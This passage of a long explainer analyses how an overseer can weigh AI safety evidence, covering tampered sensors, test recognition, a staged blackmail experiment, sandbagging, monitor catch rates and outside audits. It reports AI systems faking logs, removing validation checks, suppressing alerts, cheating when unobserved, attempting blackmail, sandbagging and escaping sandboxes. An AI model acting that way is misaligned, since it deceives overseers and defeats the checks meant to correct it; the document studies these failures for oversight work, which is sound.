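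The company would face the same problem if it trained its agent on whether reviewers approved of the week's log. That training would reward a log that looked good, whether or not the agent had behaved well.

### Sensors kept out of the training

One proposal is to install a second set of sensors and never train the model to predict their readings. The owner checks these held-out sensors before answering questions about the diamond. A model that has learned to fool the cameras might not have learned to fool a microphone or a seismograph.

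ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how held-out sensors could fail as a check. A human simulator could predict the readings of every sensor, including the held-out ones, and give the answer a person would reach after seeing them all. This need not take much more computation than predicting the cameras alone. The model might notice the extra sensors or infer them from the owner's past actions. It wouldn't need to be certain that a sensor exists, because it could predict what the sensor would show and allow for that.

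ARC considers several replies to this counterexample. In one, the owner could place sensors at random and train a model to predict what a sensor would read at any location, including places with no sensor. But every training example comes from a real sensor, so if the model can tell that a described sensor does not exist, nobody knows what its prediction would mean. And if the AI guarding the vault looks for sensors and tampers with every one it finds, the correct prediction for an imaginary sensor may be the tampered reading.

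Another reply is to investigate afterwards, for example by asking a second AI to design an experiment that would expose tampering. However, that AI could also design one that creates false signs of tampering in an honest vault. The owner might try to tell these cases apart by assuming that revealing tampering takes fewer steps than faking it. ARC gives a counterexample in which an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering leaves a mess that takes N steps to undo. Revealing 200 steps of tampering would take 10 steps, but revealing 3,100 steps of tampering would take 300. Tampering with an honest vault from scratch would take only 200, so the heavily tampered vault would look safer than the honest one.

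ARC claims only that these failures are possible, and says the proposals may work in practice. It is looking for a method that would work against any AI, however capable, while the company needs one that works against its current agent. An extra sensor may well be enough if the agent has no time or reason to look for it. For example, the company could measure network traffic on separate equipment and never mention the measurements in the agent's instructions or training. But the sensor will gradually lose its value if the company retrains the agent each time the sensor exposes a violation, because training will favour agents that the sensor does not catch, even if nobody tells them about it.

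ARC proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Researchers would start with cases where they are sure there was no tampering, and explain how the model's internal calculations lead it to predict a steady picture of a diamond. The explanation might be that light is reflecting off an object that stays put. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames of video, the picture stays steady but that explanation no longer applies, so an overseer could flag the case without knowing what the robber had done.

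This would help with any kind of tampering, including kinds nobody had thought of. But when ARC described the idea, it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and it warned that finding explanations for large models might be impossible. ARC suggested practising on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that researchers plant in a model to make it behave abnormally, because the researchers know which cases are abnormal.

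### Measurement tampering, from toy programs to working agents

Measurement tampering means making the sensors show a good outcome without bringing that outcome about. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns ARC's puzzle into four sets of test cases for detection methods. In the simplest set, the vault is a list in a short Python program. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and then the program measures how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether their printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one case, the robber removes the diamond but a hard rock stays behind, so the hardness measurement still indicates a diamond. The other two do as well, because the protector has already rewritten their code.

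Each version of this set had 5,000 trusted cases, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In half of the untrusted cases, all three measurements were positive, and a fifth of those were fakes. A detection method had to separate the real diamonds from the fakes without labels for the untrusted cases.

The most successful method overall used failed tampering attempts. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another does not, something like tampering must have happened. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the model's internal activations in those cases, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. The crew at Davis-Besse found the leak in a similar way, by noticing readings that were inconsistent with each other. The probe can work only if successful tampering produces activations similar to those of failed attempts.

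Four methods beat the simple alternatives on the vault programs. The paper describes them in one place as well short of a probe trained on the true answers, and in another as close to it. On stories about an AI that might forge bank records to meet a profit target, the best method was far from perfect. On programs that could pass their tests while being wrong, no method came close to a classifier trained on the truth. Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the fakes themselves, so the benchmark did not show how a model would tamper of its own accord.

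By 2026 developers had real examples of AI systems interfering with the checks on them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits that found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. It also describes an agent that suppressed security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages, which it took to include monitoring notifications. An agent can therefore disable a monitor without intending to deceive anyone.

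### Models that suspect a test

An agent can also make a reading unreliable without touching any instrument, by behaving well only when it thinks it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement of this by Needham and colleagues in 2025. They showed models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and scored how well the models told the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, compared with 0.996 for people. All the models guessed "test" too often.

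The ability has since spread. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. AISI sees the same trend in the most advanced models.

Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The usual method is to count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, which misses any suspicion the model does not write down. The same problem would affect tests of Google DeepMind's less monitorable Gemini 4 Argon.

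Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in real use. The test checked whether an agent would respect a warning it came across during a long task. The real cases were similar situations taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models voiced a suspicion of being tested in 57% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

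The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the real warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that this was a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

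The comparison covers only six models from one developer, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones. But the experiment with the instructions supports the explanation. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking models even though it gave the wrong success rate.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an overseer who told Fable 5.2 that this task was part of a benchmark would have seen only about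 a fifth of its usual cheating.

A visible grader can also bring out bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a version of Claude that Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. On safety tests with no hint of grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. An overseer should therefore run the same test with and without signs of grading. If the results differ, neither reliably predicts behaviour in real use.

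### A blackmail scenario with the suspicion suppressed

These comparisons change what a model reads. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead changed a model's internal state. They used a staged scenario to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail an executive. In the scenario, the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email and learns that the executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day.

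The researchers read the model's internal states with a technique called the J-lens. For each layer, it estimates which words the current activations make the model more likely to output later, averaged over many contexts. As Claude processed the emails, the J-lens detected words such as "leverage", "survival", "fake" and "fictional". The model apparently represented the scenario as artificial before writing anything.

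To find out whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers listed 28 words and word fragments that indicate a test, including "fake", "fictional", "benchmark" and "simulation". They removed the matching patterns from the model's activations as it ran. thezvi, in *No Space Like J-Space*, quotes the results:

| | Model unchanged | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that called the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
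| Runs with attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if removing the patterns had no effect, all 13 blackmail attempts would fall in the altered group only about once in 10,000 experiments. By the 3/n rule, the 180 clean runs put an upper bound of 1.7% on the rate of blackmail, but the rate with the patterns removed was probably between 4% and 12%. The clean runs accurately measured the model's behavior, but only when it could tell the scenario was fake.

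The change might still be a side effect of the intervention, because removing patterns from a model's activations can damage its reasoning. A confused model might choose blackmail for reasons unrelated to the test. But the altered model reasoned coherently. It treated the shutdown as a real threat, and in most runs it still refused to use blackmail, reasoning that it was wrong. thezvi also reports that removing everything the J-lens can detect impaired the model's internal reasoning but left most of its abilities intact, so removing only 28 words is less likely to have caused serious damage.

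It is harder to rule out that the intervention made the model too trusting. A model needs concepts such as "fake" and "hypothetical" for ordinary tasks, like judging whether an email is genuine. Without them, it might be more confident that the threat was real than it would ever be in actual use. The error could also go the other way because, as thezvi notes, the model may have had some automatic awareness of the test that the J-lens did not detect. The 7% could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in a comparable real situation.

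Removing 28 equally active but unrelated words would show whether this kind of interference produces blackmail by itself. Researchers could also leave the model alone and make the scenario more convincing. If blackmail then appeared at a similar rate, two different methods would support the same conclusion. Even without that evidence, the experiment gives good reason to think that some of the model's perfect record depended on its recognizing that the scenario was artificial.

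### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the company's overseer has no monitor and relies on a test that the agent passed before the week began. The prior probability that the agent is unsafe, meaning that it would commit a serious violation during the week, is still 10%. A safe agent always passes the test. An unsafe agent recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well enough to pass. When it does not recognise the test, it passes 10% of the time.

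Of 1,000 such agents, 900 are safe and pass. Of the 100 unsafe ones, 80 recognise the test and pass, and 2 of the other 20 also pass. Unsafe agents therefore account for 82 of the 982 passes, so a pass lowers the chance that an agent is unsafe only from 10% to 8.4%. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.82, or 1.2, compared with 10 for silence from a working monitor.

If an agent recognises that it is being tested, the result is "safe" whether or not the agent is, just as when a monitor has failed silently. The same formula therefore applies, with the chance of recognition in place of the chance of silent failure. If agents recognise the test 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1.25, even if the test catches every unsafe agent that fails to recognise it.

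More tests help if the agent's chance of recognising each one is independent of the others. An agent with an 80% chance of recognising each test, for example, would eventually fail to recognise one and be caught. But if all the tests share the same telltale signs, an agent that recognises one will recognise them all.

| Tests passed | Agent recognises all of them or none | Recognition independent each time |
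|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 8.2% | 1.5% |

Tests that a developer builds from the same templates and simulated tools are probably closer to the middle column. A hundred more passes of that kind would still leave the chance at 8.2%.

The 80% recognition rate is an assumption, and a pessimistic one for many models. Suspicion rates in OpenAI's test were similar, at 57% to 83.7%, but suspicion did not make those models behave better. The closest evidence is from Fable 5.2, whose cheating on a single task fell by about four-fifths when the prompt announced a benchmark. If the recognition rate were 20%, a pass would lower the chance to 3.0%.

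The example also assumes that safe agents always pass. If safe agents sometimes misread the purpose of a test, as OpenAI's models did, a pass is even weaker evidence of safety. If they passed only 82% of the time, the same rate as unsafe agents, a pass would not change the overseer's 10% estimate.

### Low scores that may be deliberate

A low score is reassuring on tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. A model can sandbag these tests by scoring low on purpose. According to Kumari, Anthropic says a model might do this because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or for a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces. A person could also instruct it to sandbag.

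Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the test misses the ability in 10% of capable models that try their best. A low score would lower the chance to 4% if every capable model tried its best, but only to 19% if half of them underperformed on purpose.

High scores do not have this problem, because a model cannot use an ability it lacks, but they can still mislead if the model cheats. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were trying to get information about the test they were taking.

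Low scores should worry an overseer most when they are inconsistent with the model's other results. A model that writes excellent software but fails simple security exercises deserves further investigation. The auditing experiments with sandbagging models suggest that questioning the model will not be enough.

### More realistic tests

If better tests halved the recognition rate in the company's case to 40%, a pass would lower the chance that the agent is unsafe to 4.9% instead of 8.4%. Building a test from real work can make it more realistic. OpenAI takes conversations from actual use, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them from the same point. For agents, a separate language model imitates the software tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session.

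The simulation is the weak point of such a test. OpenAI says that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested, and that a setting which seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers therefore need to measure how often each new model recognizes the test, because a low rate in earlier models may not hold for newer ones, even if the test hasn't changed.

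An overseer can also discard passes in which the agent showed signs of recognising the test. Suppose safe and unsafe agents both recognise it 80% of the time, and the overseer detects 90% of those cases. After a pass with no sign of recognition, the chance that the agent is unsafe would fall to 3.8%. The company would need more tests, because even a safe agent would produce such a pass only 28% of the time.

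Discarding passes in which the agent shows signs of recognizing the test backfires if unsafe agents are better at hiding their suspicions, because it mostly removes agents that are open about them. If the overseer detects recognition in 90% of cases for safe agents but only 50% for unsafe ones, a pass with no sign of recognition raises the chance that the agent is unsafe from 10% to 14%.

### Evidence from real use

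Monitoring a model in real use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and it does not require simulating real conditions. OpenAI describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, staff monitoring the model saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards, and then restored access.

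The staff could do this because few people were using the model and someone was watching. Real use also exposes the company to real violations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that when safeguards block an action, no one learns what the model would have done next. The work OpenAI's researchers do may also differ from what customers do.

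An agent in real use may still think someone is checking. Kumari reports that Anthropic's models may understand how people monitor them better than researchers believe, which would weaken the argument that the models cannot exploit gaps in monitoring. In the company's case, a passed test followed by a quiet week under a monitor that certainly works would leave a 0.9% chance of a violation, compared with 1.1% for the quiet week alone. The test adds very little, and even the 0.9% assumes that agents able to recognise tests are no better than others at getting past monitors.

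OpenAI also gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real use. These agents can change the task, observe the model's response and try again. The model may recognise their scenarios as artificial too, so a search that finds nothing has the same weakness as a passed test. A failure they find gives the overseer something specific to fix, although a model that believed the situation was fictional might act differently in a real one.

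### Readings of internal states

Internal readings could reveal a suspicion that a model never writes down. In another example from Anthropic, Claude processed search results containing a hidden attempt to manipulate it, and the J-lens showed "injection" and "fake" although the text mentioned neither. An overseer could use such readings to discard tests that the model had recognised as tests without saying so, or to compare its behaviour with and without the suspicion, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

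The J-lens detects only ideas that a model could put into words. The researchers calculated it from short passages of 128 tokens, so it may miss patterns that appear only in long tasks. Well-practised behaviour can also become automatic and bypass the states the J-lens measures. If developers select models for innocent-looking internal states, thezvi expects the behaviour they want to catch to move where the J-lens cannot detect it. An overseer can give these readings more weight if the developer has kept them out of training, and should treat finding suspicion as more informative than finding none.

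### Arguments from what a model is unable to do

An argument from inability holds regardless of the agent's intentions. If the company's agent cannot reach any confidential files, it cannot leak them, whatever it has guessed about the tests. Suppose the overseer's prior probability of a violation is 10%, and 80% of that comes from violations that need access to such files. Removing the access would lower the probability to 2%, or to 2.8% if there were a one in ten chance that the restriction did not work. Both figures are far lower than the 8.4% after a passed test.

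The strength of such an argument depends on whether it claims that the agent lacks access or that it lacks skill. The company can check that access is restricted by trying to open the files with the agent's credentials, and the result does not depend on the agent's cooperation. A claim that the agent lacks the skill to get around the restriction is much weaker, because it relies on tests in which the agent might have underperformed.

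Skill also increases from one model to the next. In AISI's sandbox experiment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected from the weakest sandbox far more often than earlier models had. An overseer relying on the earlier models' results would have needed to retest the sandbox before giving the new model the same access.

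## Judging a safety report whose evidence is withheld

The company can test whether its agent's credentials open a confidential file, but it has to rely on the developer's report for the tests run before release, because it cannot repeat them. Suppose the developer also runs the monitor, and on Friday it tells the overseer that its monitoring system flags 95% of test violations and that nobody escalated anything from this week's work. Both statements may be true, but how much the overseer can conclude from them depends on how the developer got from its evidence to its report.

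### How an accurate report can mislead

A report is a monitoring signal produced by its own chain of steps. Someone chooses what to measure, takes the measurements, selects the results to include and writes them up. A failure at any step can mislead the reader even if every sentence in the report is true.

Anthropic has automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used. Anthropic published a risk report during that period, in February 2026. According to the blog post *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), the report's scope did not include the feedback platforms. Someone who checked every figure in the report would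 therefore not have discovered the gap. Anthropic later scanned the saved conversations, audited 62 of them by hand and found no misuse that gave attackers usable help.

A report may also give a result without the details needed to interpret it. For example, Exame notes that OpenAI's system card does not explain why AISI's monitor did worse with the agent's reasoning, or give the number of records compared.

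Figures can be out of date or wrong. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events only up to 15 July (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). In September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on its HealthBench benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations, according to its change log (OpenAI, 2026). Correcting the record is good practice, but an overseer who had already acted on the old scores would need to know which version they came from.

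Finally, whoever writes a safety report usually has something to gain from it, such as customers or an earlier release. That incentive can influence which results they include, even if everything they report is true.

### Two views of testimony

Philosophers disagree about when people should believe testimony, which is what others tell them. David Hume argued in 1748 that people are right to believe witnesses only because experience shows that their reports usually match the facts. This view, called reductionism, holds that trust needs grounds independent of the speaker's word. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that people naturally and properly believe what others tell them, since a child who waited for proof would never learn anything. Tyler Burge defended a modern version of Reid's view in 1993, arguing that people may accept what they are told unless there are stronger reasons not to.

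A reductionist overseer would give the developer's report no weight without independent support, such as a record of past reports that later events had confirmed. But this support is mostly more testimony, from journalists, auditors and former employees. An overseer who refused to trust any of it would have little evidence by which to judge the report.

An overseer who follows Reid and Burge would start by believing the report, but the developer's interest in the outcome is a reason for doubt. On both views, the overseer therefore needs independent evidence for the most important claim, that the system is safe. The two views differ more over routine details, such as the date of a test, which the developer has little reason to misstate. Accepting those details by default leaves more time to check the important claims.

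Both views are mainly about whether a speaker is honest and competent, but an honest and competent developer can still leave things out. The overseer also needs to ask how likely the same report would have been if the system were unsafe. Suppose developers of safe systems publish a reassuring report 95% of the time, and developers of unsafe systems find enough favourable results to publish one 70% of the time. If the overseer initially thought there was a 10% chance that the system was unsafe, a reassuring report would lower that chance only to 7.6%.

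Admissions of failure are usually stronger evidence, because few organisations invent failures of their own. In July 2026 AISI lost control of Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own security tests, and the models tried to hack real targets. Within a week of discovering the problem, AISI published a 35-page report in which it questioned its own precautions, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. An overseer has good reason to believe those criticisms, but AISI may still have missed other failures.

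### What two developers report about their monitors

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied what developers publish about offline monitoring, in which AI monitors review transcripts after an agent has acted and people examine what the monitors flag. It concluded that outsiders cannot assess how well this monitoring works overall at either Anthropic or OpenAI.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic transcripts, a form of seeded case, but not how many of those transcripts get past its later filters to a human reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's figures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Most of the rest are probably false alarms. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that it has not extensively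 evaluated the summarising and human-review stages, and that it occasionally updates filters without checking whether they discard more real violations.

The next table shows how much the later stages could matter for the company. The rates are invented, except for the developer's 95%. Each rate applies to the violations left after the previous stage.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Violations left of 1,000 |
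|---|---|---|
| The monitor receives the activity | 80% | 800 |
| The monitor flags it | 95% | 760 |
| The flag survives the automated filters | 70% | 532 |
| A reviewer recognises the violation and escalates it | 90% | 479 |

The monitor flags 95% of violations, but the end-to-end rate is only 48%. If the overseer took 95% as the share of violations caught, a week without escalations would lower the estimated chance of a violation from 10% to 0.6%. At 48%, the estimate falls only to 5.5%. Perfect flagging by the monitor would raise the end-to-end rate to 50%, while a filter that kept 90% of real violations instead of 70% would raise it to 62%.

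Delay lowers the rate further. If violations are spread evenly over five working days and review takes two days, reviewers will not have escalated any from the last two days by Friday evening. Only 29% of the week's violations would have reached the overseer by then, so the overseer would have a 7.3% chance of having received one.

Multiplying rates from separate tests can also give the wrong answer, because the subtle violations that barely trigger the monitor may be the ones a filter discards. It is better to send the same planted violations through the whole system and count how many come out.

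OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is a good measure of the monitor only if employees notice a representative sample of violations, and they may notice only the obvious ones. Suppose there are 20 obvious violations and 80 subtle ones, and employees report 10 of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches all the obvious violations and a quarter of the subtle ones would flag everything the employees flagged, but only 40% of all violations. With only ten employee reports, even a monitor that misses a quarter of the obvious violations could catch all ten by chance.

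Coverage figures need similar care, because a very small share of traffic can contain the most dangerous activity. OpenAI said its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but its reasoning monitors did not run on the security evaluations in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring and now describes "universal monitoring of full trajectories" for the internal use of Astra and similar models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says its offline monitoring now covers most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents, but neither company's statement includes a catch rate.

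GovAI asks developers to publish four figures:

- the share of activity they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
- the share of those that reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also asks developers to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

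### What a missing figure suggests

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sensible buyers will assume the worst when a seller withholds a fact about a product. Suppose three developers catch 90%, 60% and 30% of violations end to end. Each knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost, but none can fake a better one. Customers know the three rates but not which developer has which, so they assume that any developer that stays silent has the average rate of all the silent ones.

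If all three developers stay silent, customers assume each has the average rate, 60%. The best developer therefore gains by publishing its 90%. The average for the other two is then 45%, so the second gains by publishing its 60%. Only the worst developer is still silent, and customers can infer that its rate is 30%.

The argument fails if developers lose enough by publishing. Suppose each loses the equivalent of 20 points. The best developer still publishes, because 90 minus 20 leaves it with 70, more than it could get by staying silent. The second would be left with 40 if it published, so it stays silent and is credited with 45. Customers can no longer tell the second developer from the third.

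It also fails if developers stay silent for security reasons. To prove its rate, a developer might have to describe the attacks that got past its monitor. If all three considered that too dangerous, even the best would stay silent, and readers could infer nothing about quality from silence.

A third problem is that some readers may not know that the end-to-end rate exists. Suppose each developer advertises a 95% flag rate, and half of the customers mistake it for the end-to-end rate. If the second developer withholds its end-to-end rate, those customers credit it with 95% and the others with 45%, an average of 70%, which is better than the 60% it would get by publishing. GovAI's list helps because readers can use it to see what is missing.

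Finally, the developer may not know the figure either. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that legal duties to report serious incidents begin when a company knows about them, and that finding out is expensive. Such duties give a company a reason not to look. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the later stages of its monitoring, so its end-to-end rate is more likely missing because nobody measured it than because the result was bad. The overseer still cannot use 95% instead, and should assume a much lower rate until someone measures it.

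GovAI knows of only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring. An overseer who criticised only the gaps in published reports would penalise these two and favour developers that disclosed nothing. The disclosure argument gives the overseer reason to assume that a silent developer's monitoring is worse, unless the developer has a good explanation for its silence.

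### Good reasons for withholding evidence

Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence. According to ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged simple ways to disable the company's monitoring, but described them only in an unredacted version. Anthropic wanted to keep the details out of search indexes and training data. A model trained on the full report might learn how to switch off its own monitor. ai.rud.is considers the decision reasonable, but still a loss of transparency.

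Developers also withhold evidence for commercial and legal reasons. Training environments and model designs are valuable to competitors. Courts can also force companies to disclose written accounts of their weaknesses, as when a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If outside assessment is voluntary, a developer that agrees to it takes on risks that a more secretive rival avoids.

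These reasons justify keeping some details from the public, but not necessarily from a vetted outsider. They also apply less to overall figures than to methods. An attacker who learned that the end-to-end rate was 48% would know that the monitoring is weak, but not how to get past it.

An outsider can sometimes check a claim without seeing the confidential evidence behind it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers report how much reasoning their models' designs allow without written text. Redwood suggests that outsiders could check these reports without seeing the designs by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims to them. A developer could then deceive the outsiders only if everyone who knew the truth kept it from them.

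### What outside checkers can see

An outside check is worth more if the checker can see evidence the developer did not choose. The main forms differ in this respect.

| Form of check | What the checker can see | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | The report and selected internal documents | Whether the documents match the live systems |
| Access to models | How a model responds to the checker's own tests | How the developer uses and monitors the model internally |
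| Access to logs and staff | Records of real activity, and people who can explain them | Activity that nobody recorded |
| Embedded evaluators | Live systems, staff and documents | Whatever the evaluators lack the time or permission to examine |

Reviewers can find weak reasoning by reading a developer's documents. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) thought some conclusions about how reliable monitoring was might be overconfident, although it did not think this led to a significant risk of sabotage. Reviewers may also receive material that the public does not. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) had a supplement that included an internal review and some results of internal monitoring, but Anthropic still chose the documents.

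Checkers with access to a model can design their own tests, but the developer still controls what the interface returns. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing, according to a passage of the model card quoted by The Stack.

Access to live systems can reveal faults that documents and model tests would not. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that changing a single setting could make an agent's traffic appear to come from somewhere else, which made monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR called this fault "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitors also missed all activity by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, and simple tricks reliably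 got past them even when they had been warned.

In 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of assurance levels for AI audits. It runs from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The level describes how thorough the audit was, not how safe the system is. A high-assurance audit can find serious problems that a low-assurance audit would miss because it examined very little.

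### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, shows what outsiders can learn from logs and staff. OpenAI planned a two-day site visit, which grew to six days as the investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts. They analysed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, using about $400,000 in computing credits.

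The investigators found that some agents had learned to fake the records of their commands, so the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. Such techniques affected about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. An overseer relying on OpenAI's logs alone would have had no reason to suspect those entries.

The investigators could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, though the published report explained how significant the redactions were. The investigation is therefore good evidence for the behaviour it found, but much weaker evidence that it found everything.

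### OpenAI's limit on AISI's tools

A developer can also weaken a check by restricting the checker's tools. OpenAI did this when it temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning text only with OpenAI's models. There was too much text for people to read unaided, so AISI had to depend on models built by the company it was checking.

If related models share blind spots, an OpenAI model run by AISI could miss the same violation as one run by OpenAI. The obvious test would be to run another developer's model on the same text and compare the results, but the restriction ruled this out.

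Exame does not give OpenAI's reason. A plausible one is that sending the reasoning text to another company's model would expose it to competitors, who could use it to train their own models. AISI could avoid that by running another developer's model on a secure computer, either its own or one at OpenAI. An overseer reading an outside evaluation should therefore find out which tools the evaluators could use as well as what they could see.

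### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. The first arrangements differ considerably in independence.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do good work, but it has more to lose from an unfavourable finding than an evaluator without those ties.

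In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access roughly comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators with a lower tier of access, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, so unfavourable results from that tier may never appear.

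OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's team will work at OpenAI for four months.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 6 people | 6 people |
| Access | Roughly that of internal risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
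| What the developer can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Information from staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share it as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

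Apollo's last condition gives OpenAI considerable control over what staff can reveal. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers then know that something is missing, which is one requirement for inferring anything from silence.

The small teams are another limitation. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. They cannot read 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, but they could sample those the filters discard. If a random sample of 300 contained no serious violations, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of serious violations at 1%. That would still allow about 1,000 a week among the discarded transcripts, so the team would also need to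 plant violations and see how many reached a reviewer.

### Questions to put to any report

- Which systems, uses and dates does the report cover, and what did the developer leave out?
- What share of planted violations reached a person who could act, and how long did that take?
- How many cases is each percentage based on, who chose them, and how closely do they resemble real violations?
- If the results had been bad, would the developer have published them?
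- For each missing figure, has the developer measured it, and what reason does it give for withholding it?
- Has a vetted outsider seen the withheld evidence? If not, why not?
- Did the outside checkers choose their own samples, tests and tools?
- Who paid the checkers, and what other business do they have with the developer?
- Could the developer block or redact the findings, and can readers tell where it did?
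- Has the developer corrected the report, or changed the model or its monitoring, since the tests?

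## Deciding whether to proceed, restrict or stop

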